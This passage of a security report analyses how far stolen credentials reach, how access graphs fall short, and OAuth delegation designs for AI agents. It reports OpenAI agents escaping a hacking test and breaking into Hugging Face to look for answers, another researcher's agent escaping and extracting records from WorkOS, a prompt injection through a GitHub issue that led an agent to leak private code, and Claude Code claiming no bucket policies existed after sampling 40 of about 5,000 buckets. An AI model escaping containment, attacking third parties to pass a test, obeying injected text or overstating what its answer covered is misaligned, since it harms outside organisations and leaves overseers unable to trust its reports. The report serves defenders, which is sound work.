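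The "Allow All" grant went through because the employee approved it and Vercel's Workspace configuration apparently let employees approve applications with such broad access. An administrator's block on unapproved applications would have prevented the grant. A narrower grant would have given the intruder less access, but it is hard to tell whether that would have stopped them without knowing how they got from Google to Vercel. If they found a login link in the employee's mail, for example, a grant without mail access would have blocked that path.

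According to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, Vercel encrypts all variables and decrypts sensitive ones only during builds. Trend Micro, however, describes variables without the "sensitive" setting as unencrypted in storage. For a defender, the important difference is that someone with access to the account can read back the saved value of an ordinary variable but not a sensitive one. Vercel has no evidence that the intruder read any sensitive variables.

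Vercel has changed this setting since the incident. The Hacker News (2026) reported plans to make new variables sensitive by default. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* describes the current system, in which customers label each variable as Config, which stays readable, or Secret, which they can replace but not view. If a developer labels a key as Config, an attacker who can view the project's variables can read it. Vercel has also retired the optional team policy that made every new variable sensitive. Because a customer's programs still need to use their Secrets, an account that can change those programs may still be able to obtain the values.

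Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables* explains that the replacement policy lets a team require each Secret to have a different value in production than in its test environments. A key stolen from a test environment then can't be used to reach the live system, as long as the two keys give access to different systems.

The chain from Context.ai may not explain every compromised account. Vercel later found a few more accounts that the intruder had compromised, along with some customer accounts that showed signs of a separate compromise that didn't appear to have started on its systems. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and was apparently spreading malware to collect keys to Vercel accounts. Vercel closed the incident on October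 16 without publishing the number of customers affected. It warned customers that deleting a project would not be enough, since the stolen keys could still open their production systems.

### Where access graphs fail

A search can't find a path through a connection that nobody has recorded. SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping attack paths, argues that this was Vercel's underlying problem, because an employee created the connection to Context.ai on a consent screen and no one at Vercel had worked out what it could reach. Even a search for the application named in Vercel's warning could have missed a second one. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security found that Context.ai's Chrome extension used a separate OAuth grant with permission to read a user's Drive files, and The Hacker News lists a different application identifier for it from the one in Vercel's warning.

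Tracing can also miss forgotten systems. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes an internal sales tool on an old platform the company was replacing. The tool combined data from customer records, support requests and customer messages. It was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for development. A researcher's AI agent, which had escaped from its test environment, found the tool and extracted records in bulk. A graph that started only from credentials in the company's inventory would have missed this path, because the agent didn't need any of those credentials.

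An incomplete search can also make a company's exposure look smaller than it is. Goldberg and colleagues gave 28 security questions about a company's Amazon cloud accounts to Sola's graph system and to two coding agents with read-only access, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They pooled the findings from all three, weighted them by importance, and scored each system on its share of the pool. On the four questions about how far a compromise would spread, Sola's system scored 0.60, Claude Code 0.28 and Codex 0.29. When asked which roles could read the storage buckets, Claude Code answered that no bucket policies existed. It had sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets and disclosed this only in a note below the answer. But 65 buckets had policies that granted read access to anyone, although other settings may have blocked some of it.

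Sola's researchers were testing their own product. The score compares the three systems only with each other, so anything all three missed would not affect it. I also expect much of the result to depend on which edges Sola chose to model.

Claude Code outscored Sola's system, 0.58 to 0.43, on the question of which secrets more than one identity could read. The graph did not index that relationship in advance.

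A graph also goes out of date. Sola builds its graph before anyone asks a question, while the coding agents read the live settings. A grant that an employee approved this morning may be missing, which makes the credential's reach look too small. A token that someone revoked last week may still appear, which makes the reach look too large. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording how long an agent's authority is valid, which would let the graph drop expired edges automatically. The other edges need the date of their last check, and a defender should confirm the important ones against the live system before relying on them.

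The basic search assumes that any one edge is enough to get through, but some steps need two things at once. For example, a stolen refresh token may be useless without the application's secret. The graph can represent such a step with a node that the search marks as reached only after it has found both. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) generalize this in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* by looking for the smallest groups of independently controlled parties that can together cause an action. Their analysis includes powers to update, recover or override a system, which ordinary diagrams often omit. In their model of a protocol from their own company, Havenlon, the normal route needs five such parties, but a route that replaces a certificate needs only three.

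Agents add a problem that better access records do not solve. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term semantic privilege escalation for a series of tool calls that are each authorized but together do more than anyone intended to allow. For example, the mail assistant can send a private file to a stranger without gaining any new access, because its token already covered both the drive and the mailbox. Common access rules don't prevent this either. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that rules based on attributes, such as a user's department or a file's label, are applied to each request separately and can't limit the combined effect of a chain of requests.

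One response is to add edges for information flow, running from one agent to another if the second can read what the first writes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses paths along these edges to screen for agents that might combine their permissions. The screen is deliberately cautious, so a defender would have to sort out false alarms. Two consecutive edges may involve different data, so a path doesn't prove that any information could travel the whole way.

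Another approach is to build the graph while the agents work. The system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) starts with the user and the first agent, then adds a node and an edge for each tool call. In its example, a user asks one agent to read a new text message, and that agent then contacts a second agent that controls the system's settings. The new edge shows a connection that the user's request gave no reason to expect. But the system clears the graph and the agents' working context after each round, so it could miss a combination of actions spread over several rounds, such as one agent saving an instruction to a file and another reading it the next day.

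## How much the attacker's skill changes the damage

A service that accepts a bearer token gives a novice the same permissions as an expert. If a credential can't be used to gain access beyond its own permissions, those permissions limit the damage anyone can do with it. This is the most defensible form of the claim that access matters more than skill, but it applies to one credential at a time, and many attackers will do far less damage than the limit allows.

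Skill can still change the outcome. An unskilled attacker may never get a credential. One who knows the systems finds the authorization paths sooner, and a careful one sets off fewer alarms and has longer to work. An attacker who can find new software flaws can also go beyond the access a stolen credential permits, because a flaw opens paths that the permissions don't allow.

### Speed and cut-off

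In the earlier worked example, a stolen token gave access to 54 resources. Suppose a slow attacker takes 2 resources an hour and a fast one takes 20, and the defender ends all access *t* hours after the theft. An attacker who takes *v* resources an hour from a reach of *R* then gets

damage = min(*R*, *v* × *t*),

which is the smaller of the two quantities. The slow attacker needs 27 hours to take all 54 resources and the fast one needs 2.7. If the defender has limited the token to 4 resources, they need two hours and 12 minutes.

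| Reach | Cut-off | Slow attacker takes | Fast attacker takes | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54 | 1 hour | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 54 | 2.7 hours | 5 | 54 | 49 |
| 54 | 24 hours | 48 | 54 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 hours | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With the wide reach, the difference in resources reached by the two attackers grows until the fast one finishes, then shrinks until the slow one catches up at 27 hours. Speed therefore matters most when the reach is wide and the cut-off comes at about the time the fast attacker finishes. With a reach of 4, the difference can never be more than 4 resources.

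By the same figures, ending the fast attacker's access after 1 hour instead of 24 protects 34 resources. Cutting the number of reachable resources from 54 to 4 protects 50, even if nobody notices the theft for a day. Against the slow attacker, the two measures are about equally good, protecting 46 and 44 resources. To hold the fast attacker to 4 resources by quick response alone, the defender would have to end access within 12 minutes of the theft.

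The table gives both attackers the same cut-off, but stealth can matter more than speed. A fast attacker who sets off an alarm and loses access after an hour gets 20 resources, while a slow attacker who stays unnoticed for 24 hours gets 48.

The formula also treats *R* as fixed. Suppose the token is limited to two repositories, but the attacker finds a flaw that opens the other 38, including the one with the cloud storage key. The reach is then 54 again, though the defender's inventory still shows 4.

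### "Highly sophisticated" and "opportunistic"

Companies often describe their attackers' skill after an incident, but these descriptions are weak evidence, partly because a company has an interest in portraying whoever got past its defenses as exceptional. Vercel rated its intruder as highly sophisticated, citing the speed of the operation and a deep understanding of Vercel's product API, the interface through which programs control its service. Both reasons concern what the intruder did after getting in through an employee's connection to Context.ai. The speed may have come from automation. Knowledge of the API is better evidence of preparation, but Vercel has not published the details outsiders would need to judge it.

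By contrast, The Hacker News reports an assessment that the Salesloft Drift campaign was opportunistic. The attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat product, to enter customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected. But "opportunistic" usually describes how attackers choose their victims, and opportunistic attackers can be very capable. Cory Michal, chief security officer of the security company AppOmni, said the same attackers were highly disciplined. They ran structured queries, searched specifically for credentials and tried to cover their tracks by deleting query jobs. Michal also thought they had picked organizations of interest rather than choosing victims opportunistically.

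The two labels therefore don't rank the attackers on a single scale of skill. The difference in access is easier to establish. Drift held tokens for hundreds of customers, so whoever stole those tokens could enter hundreds of companies' accounts. Even the most disciplined attacker could not have reached that many with a single customer's token.

### Four intrusions that used AI

AI agents can now do some of the work that used to require a skilled person. Four intrusions reported in the second half of 2026 suggest how much.

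| Intrusion | First way in | Reported speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, July | Exposed user credentials combined with software flaws | Under 13 hours from one server process to administrator access on several clusters |
| Credential theft that Google reported in September | A break-in at an organization's cloud, by an unstated route | Thousands of credentials in under six hours |
| Anthropic's business systems, October | Flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used | Under 12 hours to find a way in |
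| React2Keys, November | A known flaw in unpatched web servers | Over 50,000 credentials in about ten days |

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system it could not yet identify. OpenAI then found that the agents were its own. They had been taking a test of hacking ability, got out of the test environment, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host the answers.

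On July 10 one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. The accounts could publish material on the site but had no permission to read the secrets on its production servers. The next day an agent published a dataset that exploited a flaw in how those servers processed data, and a server returned some of its own secrets. An access graph drawn a day earlier would have had no edge from a user's account to those secrets, but the agents created one through their skill at finding flaws.

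From there, much of the intrusion relied on existing permissions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes a shared credential that gave administrator access to several internal clusters because of an old configuration error. According to OpenAI, an agent used this credential to list about 54 destinations (the match with the worked example is a coincidence). Anyone who found the credential would have had the same access.

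A different agent got a temporary credential belonging to one production machine. It could read that machine's own details, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets, apparently as intended. However, noze reports that the intruder also used such machine credentials to request new tokens, which allowed further movement. The refused agent may have missed a path that another agent found, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that a credential can't be used to gain further access.

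noze concludes that the serious damage came from identities and ordinary misconfigurations more than from code. This is fair as an account of how the intrusion spread, but the agents could not have used the shared credential without first exploiting the flaws.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. Hugging Face believes agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. A person whose attempts mostly failed might give up. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours, compared with weeks for a skilled human. Persistence substituted for a good deal of judgment here, but the main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and was running with reduced safeguards, so the case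 is weaker evidence of what a novice could do with an ordinary chatbot.

The agents also used only a small part of their access. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected to the test. OpenAI adds that they downloaded four private code repositories. An extortionist with the same access would probably have taken much more, so the attacker's goal can matter as much as skill or reach.

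The Hacker News' September report, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), covers a case from Google's threat intelligence group in which an attacker who appeared to be after money collected other organizations' credentials. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be more than 330 an hour.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attack framework made up of only an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of agent instructions and prepared playbooks for scanning and harvesting credentials. The framework fixed its own errors and changed its network addresses without an operator. Its traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses. Part of the skill was therefore in text files, which one person can write and many others can reuse, though whoever wrote these playbooks may still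 have been an expert.

It is unclear whether this case began with a software flaw. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, called it a "mass exploitation campaign", which suggests that the agents used flaws to collect the credentials, but the phrase leaves open how the attacker entered the first victim's cloud. Another intrusion in Google's report started more simply. An attacker used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers in the victim's cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. This case fits the claim more closely, since the token already carried enough permission to run up a large bill.

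In October the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the entry to vulnerabilities in business software that Anthropic used. This means the agents didn't start with a stolen credential, but the case does show how attackers can reach a company through a supplier's product.

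Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off the access that same day. The researchers saw meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages, but no customer conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

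The last part of that reply fits two explanations. Anthropic may have separated its business systems from its models well enough that no path existed between them, or the researchers may have stopped, or lost access, before finding one. Only the first explanation would show that a limit on what the researchers could reach had worked.

**React2Keys** is the security company CloudSEK's name for a campaign that exploited React2Shell, a flaw in software that many websites run on. The flaw was about a year old, and ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) notes that ready-made attack code for it was widely available. The attacker needed little skill at finding flaws and automated the search for servers that still had this one. The system checked public logs of new website certificates every three minutes, so it could probe a new site within minutes of its launch.

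*An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the stolen items logins, and *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (IntelFusions, 2026) lists cloud and AI keys, database passwords and payment credentials among them. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker also tested the credentials and stockpiled the valuable ones. Fixing the flaw does not disable stolen keys. ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker also planted their own login key on servers, which still works after the fix.

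### How far the claim holds

Two of the four cases began with a software flaw, and in the Hugging Face case the agents needed flaws to get from ordinary user accounts to production secrets. How the September case began is unknown. None of the four is a clear example of an attacker doing all the damage with a stolen credential and no flaw. The cases drew attention for their use of AI, so they aren't a representative sample, but they show that reach isn't the only thing that matters. An organization with narrowly limited tokens and unpatched servers would still have been a good target for React2Keys.

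React2Keys also shows a gap in the claim. The campaign collected an average of fewer than three credentials from each server. The damage each credential could do was still limited, but the total damage depended on how many credentials the attacker could collect, and automation raised that number. Limiting what each credential can reach protects each victim but doesn't reduce the number of victims.

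For a single organization, faster attackers strengthen the case for limiting reach. React2Keys gathered about 200 credentials an hour. At that rate, an attacker would take all 54 resources in the example in about 16 minutes, so ending access after an hour would save none of them. Limiting the token to 4 resources would still keep the loss to 4.

However, that rate comes from attacking thousands of servers in parallel, and following a path inside one company takes longer. According to noze's timeline, nearly three hours passed at Hugging Face on the evening of July 11 between the agents taking full control of one machine and gaining administrator access to several clusters. Security tools had already produced warnings, but nobody connected them in time. A quick response could have kept the agents from using the shared credential, and removing its excess permissions beforehand would have worked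 even if nobody had been watching that Saturday night.

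## Choosing whose authority an agent uses and protecting its credentials

An organization must decide whose permissions an agent uses before it can limit what the agent can access. The agent can reuse the user's credential, present a delegated token that names both the user and the agent, or have its own identity and permissions. This decision determines what a thief can do with a stolen credential and whether anyone can tell afterwards who requested an action.

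### Three designs

| | User's own credential | Delegated token | Agent's own identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach if stolen | Everything the user can do wherever the credential works | Only what the user's permissions, the agent's permissions and the token's scopes all allow | Everything the agent's account may do, for all its users |
| What the service logs | The user | The user and the agent, if the service records both | The agent |
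| How to revoke it | Cancel the credential, which cuts off the user too | Withdraw that one delegation | Disable the agent's account, which stops it for everyone |
| When it suits | Short trials with data of little value | Work on a user's own mail, files or tickets | Scheduled jobs and fixed data sets that don't depend on who asks |

Reusing the user's credential takes the least work, so it is common. Ganesan describes how coding agents use whatever credentials are already on the developer's machine, such as a GitHub personal access token or a cloud login. The service then attributes the agent's actions to the developer. Otsuka and colleagues call this impersonation and object that it loses one of OAuth's main benefits, a record of who acted for whom.

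Delegation gives an agent limited authority to act for a user and records both identities. The token typically names the user in its "sub" (subject) field and the agent in its "act" (actor) field. An ordinary OAuth token can identify the application but not the individual agent, so the service can't distinguish between the thousands of agents one application may run.

An agent with its own identity works much like a service account. Ibrahim and Li agree that agents need a distinct identity, but want an agent to act only when a user has delegated authority to it. That rule is hard to apply to a nightly job that no user started, though the job can still have a named owner.

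### One request under each design

Suppose a company's document store has 500 folders. A salesperson can read 60 of them and edit 20 of those. The salesperson asks the company's assistant to summarize every document about one customer. The documents are in two sales folders that the salesperson can read and a legal folder that they can't.

If the assistant uses the salesperson's own credential, it finds the two sales folders, and the store's log records the salesperson as the reader. If a strange request later appears in the log, nobody can tell from the entry whether the salesperson or the assistant made it. With a delegated, read-only token, the assistant produces the same summary, but the log records both the salesperson and the assistant. The store can also apply rules specific to the assistant, such as blocking its access to personnel files.

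If the assistant instead uses its own identity, it can read all 500 folders because its account serves the whole company. The search therefore returns the legal folder too, and the salesperson may learn from the summary that the company is preparing to sue the customer. The log shows the assistant reading three folders but doesn't identify the salesperson. The agent platform may have kept the request, but someone would have to match it to the log.

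A thief with the salesperson's credential can read 60 folders, edit 20 of them, and perhaps enter every other tool that accepts the same login. The delegated token lets a thief read the 60 folders until it expires, while the assistant's own credential opens all 500. But an agent's own identity doesn't always give the widest access. A nightly job that reads three folders needs an account with access to only those three, far less than most employees have.

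Many deployments will probably need more than one design. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) gives the example of an agent on Google's cloud that calls four MCP servers. The agent searches company documents with a token that the company's own server software (the backend) obtains on the employee's behalf. It queries a fixed set of database tables under its own identity, because tailoring the results to the employee would require extra mechanisms. For an outside ticketing service, Google's software holds a token that the employee approved at the vendor.

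For mail, the agent only proposes a message. Once the employee approves it, the backend gets a token based on that person's login and sends the message, so the agent never holds a mail token. This moves some of the risk to the backend. Stevens notes that an intruder who took over the backend, or anyone able to register an extra credential for it, could impersonate recently active employees in calls to the company's servers.

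### The confused-deputy condition

The salesperson's view of the legal folder is a case of the confused deputy. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for it. Let *R* be the set of permissions, so that (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R* means that *x* may access *y*. A confused-deputy failure occurs when an agent accesses a resource at a logged-in user's request and

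(user, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent does, for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it.

A service can rule this out by requiring both permissions. If *P*(user) and *P*(agent) are the sets of things each may do, and *S* is what the token's scopes cover, then a delegated request should succeed only if it falls within

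*P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *S*.

An agent that reuses the user's credential can't meet the condition either, because the service gives it no permissions beyond the user's. This is an advantage of a design that is otherwise hard to recommend. When an agent uses its own identity, the service doesn't know which user made the request, so other software has to check that user's permissions before the agent acts. The model shouldn't make this check. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal for the system to authorize or refuse.

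The check has to establish that the user is allowed to access the particular resource, not just that the user has logged in. Siu and colleagues class the confused deputy as a failure of "source authorization". However, their formal test for that property checks only whether an instruction came from an authenticated source, so the employee asking about salaries would pass it.

The condition also doesn't cover prompt injection, which needs separate defenses. The user and the mail assistant both have permission to read the mailbox, so a request can pass every test in the formula even when an attacker's injected instructions caused it.

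### When one agent delegates to another

An agent may divide a task among other agents and pass some of its authority to each. If *P*₀ is what the user delegated and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are what successive agents receive, the rule is

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ …

so that each agent gets at most what the previous one had. Security researchers call this attenuation. It should apply to actions, resources and time, so a helper's authority shouldn't outlast its parent's. Without the rule, the user's approval sets no limit on the task. An agent that can't make payments could create or call one that can.

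In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user gives an agent read-only authority to summarize invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent, but not the read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment service accepts the request. The service would have refused if the finance agent could use only the authority the user had delegated.

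A similar problem can arise over time, even if the scope doesn't change. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that is valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. By then, the user may have changed the instructions, or the task may be complete while the token still works.

Within one company, a single system can issue every agent's token and refuse any that would be broader than its parent's. Proving that no token is broader than its parent's is much harder across several companies. Otsuka and colleagues identify two obstacles. No widely deployed token format carries a chain of delegations that each service can verify. Even if one did, the services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. A program can't determine from the labels alone whether one provider's "files.read" is narrower than another's "documents.view".

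The context can also be lost when an orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, sends a helper only a short description of its part. The helper may then call a service with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. Even if the service checks that credential correctly, it cannot determine whose authority the request depends on. Ibrahim and Li add that nesting one token inside another for each step is cumbersome, and that a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed in advance.

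Macaroons, an existing type of token, let a holder derive a more limited one by adding restrictions, such as a time limit or a specific recipient. This works well if the service that checks the token understands every restriction. Newer designs for agents also record how each token derives from the last, but Surapani and colleagues describe these as early proposals that depend on tool servers adopting them.

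Even a good format would not solve every control problem. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that failures can arise between organizations' agents that no single organization's controls can reach. They list agent identity standards among what is still missing. Until those standards exist, it is safer to keep chains short and have each company check outside requests against its own rules, regardless of the accompanying token's claims about earlier steps.

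### The standards and their status

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has finished some of the parts needed for delegation and is still working on others.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Status in late 2026 | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token exchange | A new token that can name both user and agent | Published standard since 2020 | Proof of narrowing over several steps |
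| Rich Authorization Requests | Structured permissions in place of short scope labels | Published standard since 2023 | A shared vocabulary for tasks |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Access between companies' applications through the employer's login system | Working-group draft | How to verify and record which agent acted |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Tokens for agents under their own identity | Individual draft with no formal standing | Acting for a user |

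In a token exchange, the agent's program sends the authorization server the user's token along with proof of its own identity. If policy allows the exchange, the server returns a new token that lists the user and the agent in separate fields. Vendors are still adding support for this. FusionAuth, which makes login software, added token exchange for agents in version 1.70.

Rich Authorization Requests replace a label such as "files.read" with a structured description of the access requested. A request could cover reading the files in one folder but not the rest of the store. Surapani and colleagues think this helps but doesn't solve the main difficulty of turning an instruction such as "triage these tickets" into a permission a service can enforce. The agent may also request a broader permission than the task needs, and the server will grant it if its policy allows.

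The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) is for companies whose employees log in to many applications through one system, called an identity provider. A JWT is a signed token in a common format. The draft *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes the following exchange for an assistant that needs access to a company's chat service.

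1. The employee logs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The assistant sends this statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the chat service.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If it approves, it signs a grant that names the employee, the assistant's application and the chat service's authorization server.
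4. The assistant presents the grant to that authorization server and proves its own identity.
5. The server applies its own policy, which may allow less than the grant requests, and issues an access token.

The employee sees no consent screen at the chat service. The connection goes through the identity provider, so an administrator can refuse or end it in one place. In an ordinary OAuth setup, the two applications connect directly, without the identity provider's involvement. A stolen grant is also less useful than a stolen bearer token, because only the named application can redeem it, and only at the named server. If the task continues at another company's service, the assistant needs a new grant.

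The draft advises the chat service not to issue a refresh token. This removes one long-lived credential from each connected service, but the assistant may use a refresh token from the identity provider to obtain new grants. That token becomes more valuable, because a thief who also had the application's credential could perhaps use it to reach every service the policy allows. Access tokens may not be especially short-lived, and the one in the draft's example lasts 24 hours.

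ID-JAG also doesn't fully provide the delegated design. An application can include a token for the agent in its request, but the draft has no rules for checking that token. Parecki and colleagues warn that an application could combine a valid user's token with an unrelated agent's token and get a grant that overstates the agent's authority. They leave this problem to future extensions and say that the application's identity can't substitute for the agent's.

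The latest ID-JAG draft available for this report, version 04 of May 2026, was set to expire on November 22, 2026. Although the standard isn't final, Ganesan reports that enterprise identity providers have adopted ID-JAG for agents and that MCP uses it for access that employers manage. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* describes support in Keycloak, an open-source identity system. Anyone deploying ID-JAG should record which draft each product follows, since a later version may change the rules.

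For agents with their own identity, *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Campbell (2026) and co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta and Defakto Security, proposes that an agent platform sign a statement naming each agent. An administrator would configure a service once to trust the platform, and the service would then apply its own policy to each agent, including agents new to it. This saves work, but an unfamiliar agent's access then depends on the service's default policy. The November 2 draft calls itself exploratory and says it doesn't describe a shipped design. A month later, *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic had enabled beta support.

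### Protecting the credential itself

| Protection | Theft it stops or limits | Misuse it leaves possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short lifetime | Use of an old token found in a log, backup or transcript | Use before expiry, or by someone who can renew the token |
| Vault or proxy | Copying the real secret from the model's context or the agent's files | Harmful requests sent through the vault, or a break-in at the vault |
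| Cloud workload identity | Theft of permanent keys from configuration files | Requests by an attacker who runs code inside the agent's environment |
| Key-bound token | Use of a copied token on another machine | Requests from the machine that can use the key, or theft of the key as well |

Short token lifetimes work best when a system issues each token only when an action needs it. But an agent needs a starting credential to request those tokens. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping this credential separate from the tokens, so that it proves which program is running but gives no access to data. The system then decides whether to issue a token for the requested action. If the starting credential can obtain any token without further checks, short lifetimes protect very little.

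A vault stores the real credentials and gives the agent a handle that refers to one of them. In the designs that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent presents the handle, and the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that call. The key never enters the model's context, so it can't end up in the transcript. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that stealing from such an agent yields nothing usable, but this is true only if the vault makes the call itself and checks who is presenting the handle. If the vault accepts the handle from anyone, the handle is effectively another bearer token, and if the vault returns a short-lived token, that token can be copied like any other.

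Hiding the secret also doesn't limit what the agent can request. If an attacker gets the mail assistant to forward a private file, a proxy will add the correct credential to the request unless it has a rule against sending that file. Ganesan points out that the credential in the vault is usually still a bearer token, so a break-in there exposes it.

Cloud workload identity replaces a permanent key with a temporary credential that the infrastructure issues to a running program. In SPIFFE, a widely used system, software on each machine checks the program before issuing a credential. It can check the program's user account, its software image and the cloud machine it runs on, so another program can't get the same credential just by requesting it. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE with OAuth in production. The method suits servers better than developers'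 laptops, and it identifies the program but not the person using it.

An attacker who takes control of an authorized program will pass these checks. The Hugging Face intruder used temporary machine credentials to request new tokens, and so could continue without a permanent key. A workload identity's permissions need the same limits as any other account's.

DPoP, short for demonstrating proof of possession, is a 2023 standard that binds a token to a cryptographic key. The application creates a private key and a matching public key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the application sends the token and a fresh signature over details such as the address and the time. The service checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint. A thief who copied only the token can't produce the signature, because that requires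 the private key.

Mutual TLS provides similar protection through the encrypted connection. The application and the service each present a certificate and prove they hold its private key, and the service can require a token to match the application's certificate. But a request may pass through a gateway that ends one connection and starts another. Otsuka and colleagues note that services beyond that gateway can't see the original caller's certificate. A signature attached to the request can still reach those services.

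How well both methods work depends on where the private key is stored. If the key is in a file next to the token, malware can take both. If the key is in secure hardware, malware can't copy it but may still be able to use the hardware to sign requests for as long as the malware is on the machine. The defender also has to require key binding. Under the ID-JAG draft, a service may issue an ordinary bearer token when the application doesn't prove that it holds a key. The identity provider's response also doesn't state whether the grant is bound to a key, so the application has to inspect the grant to find out.

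### A one-hour token and a 90-day token

The earlier example of 54 reachable resources can show how much a token's lifetime matters. The comparison below assumes that the mailbox receives 50 messages a day and that nobody notices the theft. It also assumes that the attacker steals a one-hour access token just after it is issued, and that the 90-day refresh token works without any other secret.

| | One-hour access token | 90-day refresh token |
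| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest use | 1 hour | 2,160 hours, or more if each renewal restarts the period |
| Taken at 2 resources an hour | 2 of 54 | 54 of 54 |
| Taken at 20 an hour | 20 of 54 | 54 of 54 |
| Taken at 200 an hour | 54 of 54 | 54 of 54 |
| New messages exposed | About 2 | 4,500 |
| After revocation | May work until it expires | Yields no new tokens, but the last access token may work until it expires |

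The refresh token lasts 2,160 times as long, but it doesn't give the attacker that much more data, because at 20 resources an hour everything is copied in 2.7 hours. Cutting the refresh token's lifetime from 90 days to one day would therefore protect none of the existing resources from this attacker, and only 6 from one who copies 2 an hour. A shorter lifetime protects existing data only if the token expires before the attacker finishes copying it. It does more to protect data that hasn't arrived yet, such as the next three months of mail.

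The comparison can also overstate the danger of a stolen refresh token, since the thief may also need the application's own secret to use it. Binding the token to a key in secure hardware strengthens this protection and would probably help more than cutting the token's life to a day.

### The Agent Authenticator

Most of these measures deal with one part of the problem. Ganesan's proposal of November 2026, the Agent Authenticator, tries to combine them. It starts from passkeys, which let people log in without a password. Passkeys use a separate private key for each site, and the browser makes sure each key works only on its own site. An agent can't use passkeys directly because each login needs a human gesture.

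Ganesan examines five incidents and identifies four classes of failure.

| Failure class | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambient bearer secrets | The agent and other programs on the machine can read credentials that work from anywhere | Keep a separate key for each service in secure hardware |
| Controls inside the agent | Whatever misleads the agent can also switch off its safeguards | Put the checks in a separate program |
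| Over-broad scope | A credential permits more than the task needs and lasts too long | Require a signed list of permitted services and actions, with an expiry date |
| Missing attribution | The service can't tell the agent from the person or see who approved the action | Give each agent its own credential, linked to a named person |

One of the incidents, from 2025, involved a token with too broad a scope. An attacker posted a malicious issue, a type of comment, in a public GitHub repository. An agent read it and copied material from private repositories into a public page, using a single token that covered every repository its user could reach. In other cases, settings files in a repository bypassed coding agents' trust prompts, which is a failure of controls inside the agent. Missing attribution is not the stated root cause of any of the five incidents, so support for that class comes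 more from argument than from these examples.

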